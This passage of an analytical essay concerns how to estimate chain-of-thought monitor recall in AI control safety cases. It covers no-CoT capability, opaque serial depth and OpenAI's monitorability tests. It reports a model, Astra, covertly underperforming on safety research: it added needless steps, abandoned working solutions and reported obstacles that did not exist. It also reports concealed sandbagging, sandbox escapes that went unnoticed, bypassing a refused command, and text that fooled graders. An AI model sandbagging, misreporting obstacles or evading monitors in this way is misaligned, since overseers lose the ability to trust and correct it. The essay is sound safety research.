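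This weakens the inference from the mathematics test, because GPT-5.5 is an older OpenAI model than Astra. Astra may have failed because mathematics is hard to hide in that particular software work, and it might do better with an easier hidden task or a more convenient cover. Schulz and colleagues warn that the records of real agents contain similar opportunities and recommend that monitors examine them closely.

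### How hard the testers tried

A negative result is also weaker evidence if the testers didn't bring out everything the model could do. Schulz and colleagues tested frontier models only with prompts, the weakest of their three methods, and trained only smaller models. Within each method, the more capable model was the one that learned to reason covertly. In one RL experiment on the convenient task, they rewarded only the final answer. A model with 35 billion parameters stayed at chance, while one with 397 billion reached 100% accuracy by step 30. They say they would welcome the leading companies applying such training to their own models.

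OpenAI's mathematics test also relied on instructing the model, so it can't set an upper limit on what a better-prepared Astra could do. The test doesn't cover later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which would need their own tests.

There is no evidence that Astra failed the mathematics test on purpose, but it hid its sandbagging so well elsewhere that its readable CoT doesn't rule this out.

Schulz proposes a test that would be harder to sandbag. Testers use RL to teach one copy of the model to encode its reasoning on one kind of task, and another copy to do so on a different kind. They save the successful texts from both. They then fine-tune a fresh copy on the first set of texts, then on the second, and measure how long it takes to learn each. If the first set takes much longer, the fresh copy probably lacked the skill before, but if it learns both quickly, it probably had the skill already.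 The fresh copy can't hold back as it could in RL, because the fine-tuning supplies the examples.

The proposal assumes that learning to encode reasoning on one kind of task makes it easier to learn on another, which was untested when Schulz suggested it. The later experiments give some reason to doubt this, since the difficulty varied so much with the cover task. If the skill doesn't transfer, both rounds of training could take equally long even in a model that had never encoded anything, so testers would have to compare the training times with those of an older model that they are confident lacks the skill.

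## Measurements of what models can do without written reasoning

Testers can instruct or train a model to hide its aim, but they can't be sure that a better attempt wouldn't have worked. A developer can avoid having to invent adversarial reasoning by measuring what the model can do when it writes no reasoning. If the model can't do a harmful task this way, it has to write down some of its thinking to do the task, and a monitor can look for it there. If the model can do the task, the developer assumes that its written reasoning won't reveal the harm and relies on other safeguards.

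### A safety case in two parts

Schulz starts from evidence that a CoT can leave out the considerations that decided an answer, so a developer can't treat it as a true record of the model's thinking. His safety case therefore makes two claims, that the model can't cause the catastrophe without using its CoT to track intermediate steps, and that the monitor will catch the model if it uses its CoT this way.

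His example is a model that escapes by copying itself off the company's servers. Testers would switch off the model's reasoning, give the model the tasks involved in escaping, and show that it fails. They would then switch the reasoning back on and show that the monitor flags any reasoning about escape, including reasoning the model has tried to encode.

This safety case doesn't require the CoT to be completely honest. The model may write irrelevant things in it and do some thinking without writing it down, as long as the unwritten thinking isn't enough for the harmful task. But the argument covers only one danger at a time, and a way to cause a catastrophe that doesn't require monitorable reasoning needs a separate safety case.

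### Tests that measure too much or too little

For the first claim, Schulz proposes running the usual tests of dangerous capabilities without letting the model use a CoT, and finding the best performance it can reach that way. Blocking the part of the output reserved for reasoning isn't enough, because the model can reason in its answer instead. For example, it might write out every step of solving an equation in its reply to the user. The test would then overestimate the model's no-CoT capability, so testers have to make the model answer without writing out any working.

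Measuring what a model can do without written reasoning is harder with agents, because their commands are themselves text. An agent can put a plan in a code comment, save notes to a file or use a tool to do a calculation. If testers forbid all of this, the agent can hardly work, and if they allow it, they measure what the agent can do with a little written reasoning. Allowing it is probably right for a control evaluation, since an action-only monitor would see the comments and files too.

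Overestimating what a model can do without written reasoning makes a developer too cautious, but underestimating it is worse, because the developer may then trust a CoT that the model doesn't need. One cause of underestimation is that a model can benefit from meaningless text. It does some computation at every token position, and later positions can use the results from earlier ones. Schulz cites experiments by Pfau and colleagues in which models did better after filler tokens. Filler lets a model work on several things in parallel, though the model doesn't write down a result that the next step could start from.

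A hostile model could reason about a hidden problem while writing innocent-looking engineering notes. In deployment it may write thousands of tokens this way, so a test that demands an instant answer understates what it could do. Testers should let the model produce filler before it answers and test several amounts of filler.

Sandbagging also makes a test underestimate a model's ability, and without a CoT there is no written reasoning that could reveal it. Models often consider that they may be in a test. 凤凰网 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its CoT. Neither fact shows sandbagging, but a model inclined to sandbag would often be able to tell when it was being tested.

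Fine-tuning is a better remedy here than in tests of concealment, because testers who have the correct answers can train the model to give them directly, without writing any example reasoning. If the training also teaches the model something new, the estimate of its no-CoT capability will be too high, which keeps the evaluation conservative.

### The no-CoT time horizon

A time horizon expresses a model's ability in human working time. Testers take problems of varying difficulty, estimate how long a skilled person needs for each, and find the human time at which the model solves half the problems. The no-CoT time horizon is the same measure for a model that must answer without writing any reasoning.

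AISI used problems from mathematics competitions to measure what models can do without written reasoning. OpenAI's system card reports a result of 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, a ratio of almost nine. 凤凰网's account of AISI's December report gives about 40 minutes for Astra, measured by the time a strong competition student would need, and at most about 6 minutes for earlier models. Neither source explains why the two sets of figures differ, but both show a large increase. A developer making a worst-case argument should use the 40-minute figure.

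AISI warned that contamination may have inflated its estimate for Astra. Competition problems and their solutions are public, and a model trained on them may reproduce an answer that it couldn't have worked out. An inflated estimate would make a safety case more cautious than necessary, but it could also make the trend look steeper than it is if Astra's training data included more of the problems than Sol's did. The obvious check would be to test on new, unpublished problems.

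A 50% success rate is also a generous standard for calling a task out of reach. A common way to model success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Take $h=30.9$. If $\beta$ is 2, the model still succeeds one time in ten on tasks of about an hour and a half, and one time in a hundred on tasks of about five hours. If $\beta$ is 1, those lengths become 4.6 hours and 51 hours. (Both values of $\beta$ are only illustrations.) A hostile model might accept a success rate of 1% if its failures went unnoticed, so an inability claim needs the horizon at a low success rate, and that is much harder to measure because it depends on rare successes.

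### The trends in AISI's December report

The Astra result is part of a longer series. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) uses expert interviews to describe how AI systems might become harder to monitor. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models, and Taylor and colleagues published the results on 2 December.

Models' capability without a CoT and their control over the CoT both rose. Monitors that read only actions also did worse in AISI's simulated sandboxes, which matters because developers fall back on these monitors when they can't trust the CoT. In the weakest sandbox, the newest model tested, which AISI identifies only by the codename Derwent, escaped without an alarm in 32% of the attempts it made, according to 凤凰网. That rate is lower than Claude Mythos 5.2's 45% but higher than earlier models' rates. However, the monitor caught nearly all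 the escapes that required the most complex actions.

OpenAI's tests show how the rise in no-CoT capability affects monitoring when nobody asks the models to hide anything. Astra's CoTs were less monitorable than Sol's, mostly because they were shorter and omitted or weakened the evidence. Astra also left its CoT empty or nearly empty more often. On several tests, the gap in monitorability largely closed when OpenAI compared longer CoTs of equal length.

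The attacks on OpenAI's decoy storage system are more worrying. When Astra had information that a monitor was reading its CoT, it wrote much less reasoning, and some of its successful attacks at the highest reasoning efforts had no CoT at all, only tool calls. So Astra can carry out at least one kind of complete attack without CoT, as well as do mathematics. The full-context monitor still caught all of these attacks.

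According to 凤凰网, AISI concluded that monitoring remains useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. AISI saw no sign that the trends would reverse by themselves.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

The first claim in Schulz's case depends on the model's architecture as well as its skill, because it relies on an ordinary Transformer's need to write down intermediate results. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantified this need using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable step such as a written token. They calculated upper bounds on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models.

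Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a more specific standard for which steps count as interpretable. Roughly, a step counts if it produces text whose meaning the model first learned by imitating human writing, even if later training has made that text hard to read. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, the web version of that work, gives an approximate formula for a standard Transformer with $L$ layers, an internal state of $d$ numbers and a context of $S$ tokens:

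$$\text{depth}\approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\bigr)$$

A model with 60 layers, $d=4{,}096$ and $S=131{,}072$ has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. Writing a 30,000-token chain of thought doesn't increase this depth, because the computation returns to text after every token.

Some designs remove that return to text. A looped Transformer runs its layers several times before it produces a token, so four loops would raise the depth in the example to 19,680. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal state back into its first layer instead of writing text. A thousand such steps would raise the depth to 4.92 million. For comparison, Redwood Research found no open-source model with a written CoT and a depth above 17,000.

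Depth has three advantages over a capability test. A developer can calculate it before training the model, and the model can't sandbag it. It also sets an upper limit on how many steps the model can take in sequence without writing, whereas a capability test finds only some of what the model can do. But nobody knows how to convert a depth of 5,000 into a list of harmful tasks that the model can't plan.

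A modest change in depth isn't enough to show that no-CoT capability has changed modestly, as Astra illustrates. Redwood Research mentions reports that Astra may be a looped Transformer, and quotes OpenAI's Pachocki as saying that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Redwood Research thinks its depth could possibly be double or triple that of OpenAI's previous models, but AISI's estimate of the no-CoT horizon rose by far more than that. Training data, other changes to the model and contamination could all have contributed to the rise.

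Even small models can do much of their reasoning without writing it down. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared versions of a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. The version that answered immediately got 25.5% right, and the version with a written CoT got 61.9%. Two versions with latent reasoning got 55.5% and 56.1%, so they kept more than four-fifths of the gain from written CoT while writing only the answer.

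The study then tested whether a monitor could still tell what had influenced these models. The researchers added the correct answer to each question as a hint, fine-tuned the models to use these hints, and had monitors judge whether the hint had changed the model's answer. The most consistent monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It worked for both written and latent reasoning. On mathematics, monitors that read the written CoT could match the probe, because the written steps often didn't lead to the model's answer. On common-sense questions, the written CoT helped monitors less. It hadn't improved the models' accuracy on those questions either, so the models didn't need it.

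Overall, the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was written. This is encouraging for oversight in general, since a monitor may still be able to detect a behaviour when the model doesn't write out its reasoning. But it gives little support to a control case, because the models weren't trying to hide anything and the researchers trained the probe on labelled examples of the behaviour. A developer won't have such examples for a harmful plan that nobody has thought of.

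Anyone testing Schulz's first claim on a model with latent reasoning would have to let the model take as many latent steps as it can in deployment. Its no-CoT capability might then include nearly everything it can do, and the two-part safety case would fail on its first claim.

### A scoring rule

No-CoT measurements also let a developer score a monitor without inventing adversarial reasoning. The developer runs each attack in the test set with the model's reasoning switched off. If the model can still complete the attack, it could fill its CoT with a cover story, so the developer counts only the recall of an action-only monitor. For the remaining attacks, the developer counts the full recall of a monitor that also reads the CoT.

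Write $q$ for the share of attacks within no-CoT reach, $R_a$ for recall on actions alone and $R_f$ for recall with the reasoning. Then

$$\text{miss rate}=q\,(1-R_a)+(1-q)\,(1-R_f)$$

In the invented example of the three-step plan, recall is 60% for attacks within the model's reach without written reasoning and 98% for the rest. If 40 of 100 attacks are within reach, the monitoring misses 16 of those and 1.2 of the other 60, for a miss rate of 17.2%. If the company's next model has a longer no-CoT horizon that brings 80 attacks within reach, the miss rate rises to 32.4%, even though nobody has changed the monitor.

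The rule assumes that every attack beyond no-CoT reach needs reasoning that is incriminating as well as necessary, which was Mowshowitz's objection to OpenAI's conclusion. It also assumes that the model can't encode that reasoning. The 98% is a further weak point, since it comes from candid reasoning, and a hostile model would at least try to be discreet. The same example had a recall of 85% for a model told to conceal its aim:

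| Attacks within no-CoT reach | Miss rate if recall on the rest is 98% | Miss rate if recall on the rest is 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 2% | 15% |
| 40 of 100 | 17.2% | 25% |
| 80 of 100 | 32.4% | 35% |
| 100 of 100 | 40% | 40% |

The choice between the two recalls matters most for weak models. Once a model can carry out most attacks without written reasoning, the evaluation's result depends almost entirely on how well the monitor performs on actions.

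A developer who can't run every attack without a CoT might sort them by AISI's time horizon instead. This assumes that results in mathematics carry over to agentic work, and there is little evidence for that yet. AISI's published pre-release tests of Astra's monitorability involved no agentic work, because AISI couldn't complete the agentic evaluations in time. A competition problem gives the solver everything at the start, while an agent has to find things out as it goes. An agent can also keep intermediate results in files and command outputs, which the mathematics test doesn't allow. An attack that would take a person six hours may consist of ten-minute decisions with a command after each one, and Astra might manage all of them without a CoT. Sorting by total time would then wrongly class the attack as one Astra can't carry out without a CoT. The longest stretch of thinking between two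 actions is probably a better guide, but running the attacks is better still.

The developer should also measure $R_a$ on only the attacks the model can carry out without a chain of thought. These are likely to be the simpler ones, so if the monitor catches complex escapes more easily than simple ones, as in AISI's sandboxes, its average recall on actions will overstate its recall on these attacks. If $R_a$ were 50% on them, the miss rate with 40 such attacks would be 21.2% instead of 17.2%. The developer can rely on $R_a$ only if the action-only monitor runs separately, because a cover story can mislead a monitor that sees the full context.

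Finally, the formula averages over the attacks in the test set, which assumes that the model tries each kind of attack as often as it appears there. A hostile model that can choose would pick an attack it can carry out without CoT, and would then have a 40% chance of going unnoticed, whether 40 such attacks were available or only one. The average is appropriate only if the model's opportunities, rather than its preferences, determine which attack it tries. A developer who can't show that should use the 40% figure, or make sure that the attacks the model can carry out without CoT can't do serious damage.

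## Estimates from a model's own unedited reasoning, and what they concede

Scoring a monitor by a model's no-CoT capability leaves out a good deal of evidence. A model may write down a harmful plan even when it could have carried it out without doing so, and a monitor would then catch it. Testers can count this evidence if they instead restrict the red team. The red team still chooses the goal and the harmful actions, but it is not allowed to write the model's reasoning or give instructions about it. The monitor then reads the model's own unedited reasoning.

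This restriction is hard to apply because everything in a prompt affects the reasoning somewhat. "Delete the backups" only sets a goal, while "Delete the backups before the staff notice" also makes the model think about what the staff can see. A workable rule would let testers give the model true information about its situation (including its safeguards, as in any control evaluation) but forbid them to tell it how to reason. Testers can also avoid setting a harmful goal by putting the model in situations where it tends to misbehave without being asked.

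### OpenAI's three types of test

The 13 evaluations in 24 environments that OpenAI describes in *Monitoring Monitorability* mostly work this way, and they fall into three types.

An *intervention* test runs the same question many times with and without a change, such as a hint that a Stanford professor favours answer D. If the model picks D more often with the hint, the hint must have caused the increase, and the monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether it influenced the answer. A *process* test uses problems that can be solved in only a few known ways. For example, working out a muon's speed from its lifetime and the distance it travelled requires one of three methods from special relativity. A model that gets the answer right has almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find it in the reasoning. An *outcome-property* test checks for something that testers can establish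 from the result alone. If a coding task is impossible and the program passes every check, the model must have tampered with something, and the monitor should notice. This type includes side-task tests like those in a control evaluation.

The paper scores monitors by g-mean², which Xiong and colleagues also used. It is recall (the true positive rate) multiplied by the true negative rate (TNR), the share of harmless cases that the monitor clears. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. The score doesn't depend on how common a behaviour is, so OpenAI can compare models that misbehave at different rates.

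A developer can't use this score directly in a control case, because monitors with the same score can have very different false-alarm rates. A monitor with 90% recall and a 90% true negative rate (TNR) scores 0.81, and so does one with 82% recall and a 99% TNR. At a company with 10,000 honest jobs a day, the first raises 1,000 false alarms a day and the second raises 100. OpenAI didn't set its monitors to a fixed false-alarm rate and left that to future work.

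The intervention tests are also lenient about recall. Suppose a model picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, so the monitor gets a perfect recall score if it flags 60 of every 85 D answers. In the paper's example, the model followed the hint in 80 of the 85 cases and guessed D by luck in the other five. The monitor could therefore miss a quarter of the real cases and still get a perfect score. OpenAI uses the minimum because testers can't tell which answers the hint caused. That is reasonable for comparing models, but it is unsafe for a control estimate because it can overstate the monitor's recall.

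### What the tests found

OpenAI found most models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer chains of thought generally helped, so a figure measured at high reasoning effort doesn't apply to the same model at low effort. A company could often get the same capability from a smaller model that reasons for longer, which would be easier to monitor but cost more to run. Monitors also did better when OpenAI asked the model follow-up questions and showed the monitors the reasoning behind its replies. Monitorability didn't decline much overall during two large reinforcement learning runs, though it dipped in the middle of one.

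In the outcome-property tests, OpenAI looked for harmful cases that its monitors had failed to flag, and nearly everywhere it found only labelling mistakes. The exception was a set of tasks that the model couldn't complete because a tool or some information was missing. On these tasks, the model could falsely claim to have done the work without any reasoning, and some of the CoTs revealed nothing.

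OpenAI used only its own models as monitors. Those monitors may have read other OpenAI models' reasoning more easily than that of outside models, so comparisons between companies are less reliable than comparisons among OpenAI's own models.

### Problems with the method

Researchers who worked with the released tests in 2026 found that many intervention questions are excluded because the hint has no clear effect. With three open-weight models, between 3% and 24% of the questions in a dataset qualified on average. Different questions qualify for different models, so two models' scores on the same test come partly from different questions.

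OpenAI had run into a related problem in a paper that showed monitorability falling on a sandbagging test late in a training run. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, attributed the fall to chance. The model had almost stopped sandbagging, and the old method counted some of its ordinary wrong answers as sandbagging that the monitor had missed. The corrected method uses some samples to decide whether a question qualifies and the rest to score the monitor.

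The coding tasks meant to be impossible have a different fault, because some of them can be solved. OpenAI sets the length limit by shrinking a known solution. For one problem this gave a limit of 96 characters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved it honestly in 93. The test labels that solution as cheating, so a monitor that correctly finds no cheating is marked as having missed it. Other limits were so absurd that the model took them for typing errors and relaxed them, and it is arguable whether that counts as cheating. When the researchers counted only clear cheating, scores on two versions of the task rose by about 17 points, so here the fault had made the model look harder to monitor than it was.

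A more serious criticism is that only the outcome-property tests concern harmful behaviour. A model that reliably mentions a professor's hint may not mention that it is sabotaging a server. OpenAI replies that scores on neutral tests correlate to some extent with scores on misbehaviour in current models, and that better-behaved models may soon misbehave too rarely to measure directly. This is a good reason to use neutral tests to spot a decline, but a much weaker reason to use them to estimate recall on sabotage.

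### Astra when nobody asks it to hide anything

OpenAI ran the corrected tests on GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol from the chain of thought alone. Its full-context scores were also significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths, but its action-only scores were higher.

Some of that last improvement was real, because on two tests Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But part of it came from a task that involved concealing confidential figures in a document, where Astra scored better because it was worse than Sol at hiding the violation. OpenAI adds that Astra didn't intend to conceal any less.

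In short CoTs on the impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI calls Astra's wording mildly euphemistic and doesn't take it as evidence of deliberate concealment. For a control case, it hardly matters whether the euphemism was deliberate, because the monitor loses the same evidence either way.

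Less revealing reasoning also affects estimates of how often a model misbehaves. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with each model and judged misbehaviour by reading the CoT. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol, the monitor must have caught less than half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Astra also did better in tests that depend on actions. For example, after a safeguard refused a command, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. But some of the drop in flags could come from the drop in monitorability, and the replay can't separate that from a real drop in misbehaviour.

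### Poor work that the reasoning didn't explain

In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra was doing strangely poor work on safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. OpenAI published a report in November, which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In most of the sessions where Astra underperformed, its chain of thought showed no obvious decision to do so, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

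OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, it changed only names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the other. Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI then left out more and more runs to see where the gap came from:

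| Runs left out | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Explicit refusals | 5 points |
| Those, and runs whose CoT stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Those, and runs whose CoT expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Users can see refusals, so leaving those out, the hidden part of the gap is about 5 points. Runs in which the model states a decision to withhold help account for only 0.3 of those points, or 6%. This estimate is rough because leaving out runs also changes the mix of tasks. A monitor looking for such statements would therefore have missed nearly all of the hidden gap.

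Ethical doubt is a much better signal, but it is too common for the company to investigate every case. It appeared in 7.9% of the CoTs from employees' safety-related requests and 2.9% of those from capabilities requests. At 10,000 jobs a day, flagging every doubt would raise between 290 and 790 alarms, but the company can investigate only 100.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, but it can't rule out motives that never appear in the CoT. Marcus Williams of OpenAI, quoted by Thezvi, suggests that the model finds such tasks sketchy and doesn't want to refuse openly. Neel Nanda objects that an aligned model would just tell the user. If Williams is right, Astra's ordinary reasoning left out the decision even though the model wasn't trying to evade anyone. That is in one way worse for monitoring than deliberate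 scheming would be, because a hostile model that behaved this way wouldn't need any skill at concealment.

Testing before release didn't reveal the problem. AISI tested Astra on safety research tasks in a simulated AI company and found no unprompted sabotage. Doing less work than one could is subtler than sabotage, so the two results don't contradict each other. But testers see a model's natural behaviour only in the situations they think to test, and OpenAI built its matched pairs after researchers had complained.

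### The concession, stated exactly

Let $R_{\text{own}}$ be a monitor's recall on harmful actions that come with the tested model's own reasoning. Let $e$ be the total variation distance between that reasoning and what a hostile model would write when taking the same actions, averaged over the attacks. By the same argument as in the earlier derivation,

$$\text{recall against the hostile model}\;\ge\;R_{\text{own}}-e$$

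The test measures $R_{\text{own}}$ and provides no information about $e$. If a company measures 98% and can tolerate a miss rate of 5%, it has to show by other means that $e$ is at most 0.03. Without that evidence, the 98% is only the probability that the monitor detects a hostile model given that it reasons as the tested model does.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain from a model's internal computation to its written reasoning to the monitor, with separate limits at each link. A monitorability score shows that the whole chain worked for the tested model in the tested situations. To extend that result to a hostile model, a developer has to support four further claims.

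One assumption behind these estimates is that training hasn't taught the model to leave its aims out of its reasoning. OpenAI checked whether its own tests would reveal this. It rewarded one small model for CoTs that made its later actions hard to predict, and another for not mentioning three topics, including reward hacking. The tests easily detected the effects of the first model's training, which drastically shortened its reasoning and eventually produced CoTs made up of filler words such as "Weasel". The second model's training lowered the score on only one of the 13 evaluations, and only slightly. OpenAI suspects that the forbidden topics came up too rarely in training to have a larger effect. Still, a developer can't conclude from a good overall score that a model hasn't learned to omit a particular subject. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning created this kind of narrow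 pressure. To check for such omissions, the developer needs the training records and tests aimed at the omissions that would matter most.

The reasoning must also stay the same when the stakes or the monitoring change. Testers can run the same tasks with and without telling the model it is monitored, and Astra wrote less when it knew. They can't vary the stakes nearly as well, because no test offers a real chance to escape. The underperformance results suggest that small changes can matter. Presenting a task as safety research made Astra do less, and adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half.

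A developer also has to show that the model isn't gaming the test, for example by reasoning candidly only when it suspects an evaluation. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. More realistic tests help; in OpenAI's replay of employees' tasks, Astra showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of cases, though both figures count only awareness that the model wrote down.

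Finally, the estimate holds only if no later training alters the reasoning. IT之家 reports that the gap between Astra's work on safety and on capabilities was close to zero early in its reinforcement learning and grew to six points by the end, so a test on an early version would have missed it. A developer therefore has to repeat the estimate after any further training.

### From control towards trust

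A developer who relies on $R_{\text{own}}$ still assumes, as a control case requires, that the model's actions are hostile, but also assumes that its reasoning would remain as open as before. This could be true, because a model could acquire a bad goal and still think out loud. But the second assumption is about the model's inclinations, which makes that part of the control case a trustworthiness case. The evidence for it (training records, consistent behaviour, no sign of gaming) is the same evidence a developer would use to argue that the model won't attack in the first place.

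The overlap can lead a developer to underestimate the risk. In the earlier invented example, the monitor has 98% recall on candid reasoning and 60% on actions alone. A developer who puts the chance of a hostile model at 1% might multiply it by the 2% miss rate and get 0.02%. But if the developer is wrong about the model's goals, the evidence that it reasons openly is probably wrong too. If half of all hostile models would hide their aims well enough that the monitor could rely only on their actions, the miss rate against a hostile model is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40%, or 21%. The combined risk is then 0.21%, about ten times the first figure.

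A safety case can legitimately use evidence of a model's trustworthiness as long as readers can see where it enters the argument. *Safety Cases* (2024) summarises such arguments in flow charts that show how the claims connect. In such a chart, "a hostile version of this model would reason as the tested version does" should have its own box, with its own evidence underneath. A Google DeepMind safety case argued that the company's models were not capable of scheming, and it assumed that oversight of models would work at least as well as oversight of employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the company asserted this baseline without demonstrating it, and that the baseline might not last, since models may help to write the monitors that later oversee them. A reviewer could object in the same way to an unsupported assumption about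 reasoning.

### For and against restricting the red team

The best argument for restricting the red team to the model's own unedited reasoning is that it preserves differences between models, which disappear when the red team may write anything. Tests with unedited reasoning showed that Astra was harder to monitor, which a developer needs to know before release. The result also doesn't depend on how well the testers write or how long they search for a good prompt.

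A low score is particularly useful because a hostile model can presumably reveal as little as the same model does by default, or less. If a monitor misses most of a behaviour in unedited reasoning, it will probably miss most of it in a hostile model's reasoning too. The underperformance report is strong evidence of this kind, so a developer can give up on catching admissions of underperformance in the CoT without running an adversarial test.

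One objection to forbidding instructions about the reasoning is that it removes what a control evaluation exists to test. Under that restriction, evaluators would never have found that Astra can hide its sandbagging from a specialised monitor. The loss is greatest for behaviours like sandbagging, where developers most need the chain of thought.

A model's text can also mislead a monitor when nobody has edited the model's reasoning. OpenAI found a few cases during training in which text in a model's final response fooled its monitors, although no red team had asked for it. The text looked as if it might have been designed to fool the system that graded the model.

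### What practitioners rely on

Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profit organisations and universities. They treat written reasoning as one of five sources of information for oversight, along with a model's behaviour, its internal activations, its memory and training for honesty. They conclude that current oversight depends on properties that are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes, and they recommend that developers track and publish changes in those properties. The ordinary tests on unedited reasoning are well suited to tracking such changes. They also recommend investing in other methods to fall back on, which makes sense only if a good score on today's model does not guarantee a good score on the next one.

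During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system become more important. For Astra's public release, OpenAI calls the model's alignment the main means of preventing harm and says there is "no substitute" for it. Monitoring mainly shows what the model is doing and adds some protection. OpenAI released Astra despite its lower monitorability because it judged the model more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. It says it won't accept a further decline in monitorability beyond some limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but the system card doesn't specify the limit.

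An estimate from unedited reasoning suits the public release fairly well, because OpenAI's argument there already relies on trusting the model, and the estimate indicates how much misbehavior the monitors will catch. It is a poor fit for the training stage, where OpenAI relies on monitoring because it can't yet rely on the model's alignment. A recall figure that holds only if the model reasons openly would make the argument depend on alignment again.

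### Reporting both figures

A developer could publish the recall on unedited reasoning next to a more pessimistic figure, such as recall on actions alone. Write $p$ for the probability that a hostile model would reason as the tested model does. If an action-only monitor runs separately as a backstop, the invented figures of 98% and 60% give

$$\text{miss rate}=0.02\,p+0.40\,(1-p)$$

To keep the miss rate under 5%, the company needs $p$ to be at least 92%. Reviewers can then ask whether the evidence on training, stakes, gaming and later changes justifies 92% confidence. If they saw only the 98%, they wouldn't know to ask. At present it is hard to see how anyone could defend 92% for a model like Astra.

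The comparison works only if both figures use the same attacks, monitors and false-alarm rate. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports adversarial and non-adversarial results separately, which is better than blending them, but the two sets of results mostly cover different tasks and use different scores. A reader can compare them directly only where OpenAI ran one task under several conditions, as it did with sandbagging and the attacks on a decoy storage system.

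Publishing two numbers also lets people quote the one they prefer. A company could reduce that risk by using the pessimistic number in its control case and the other to track changes between models. For some attacks, such as those on the decoy, the choice of number won't matter, because the full-context monitor caught them all in every condition.
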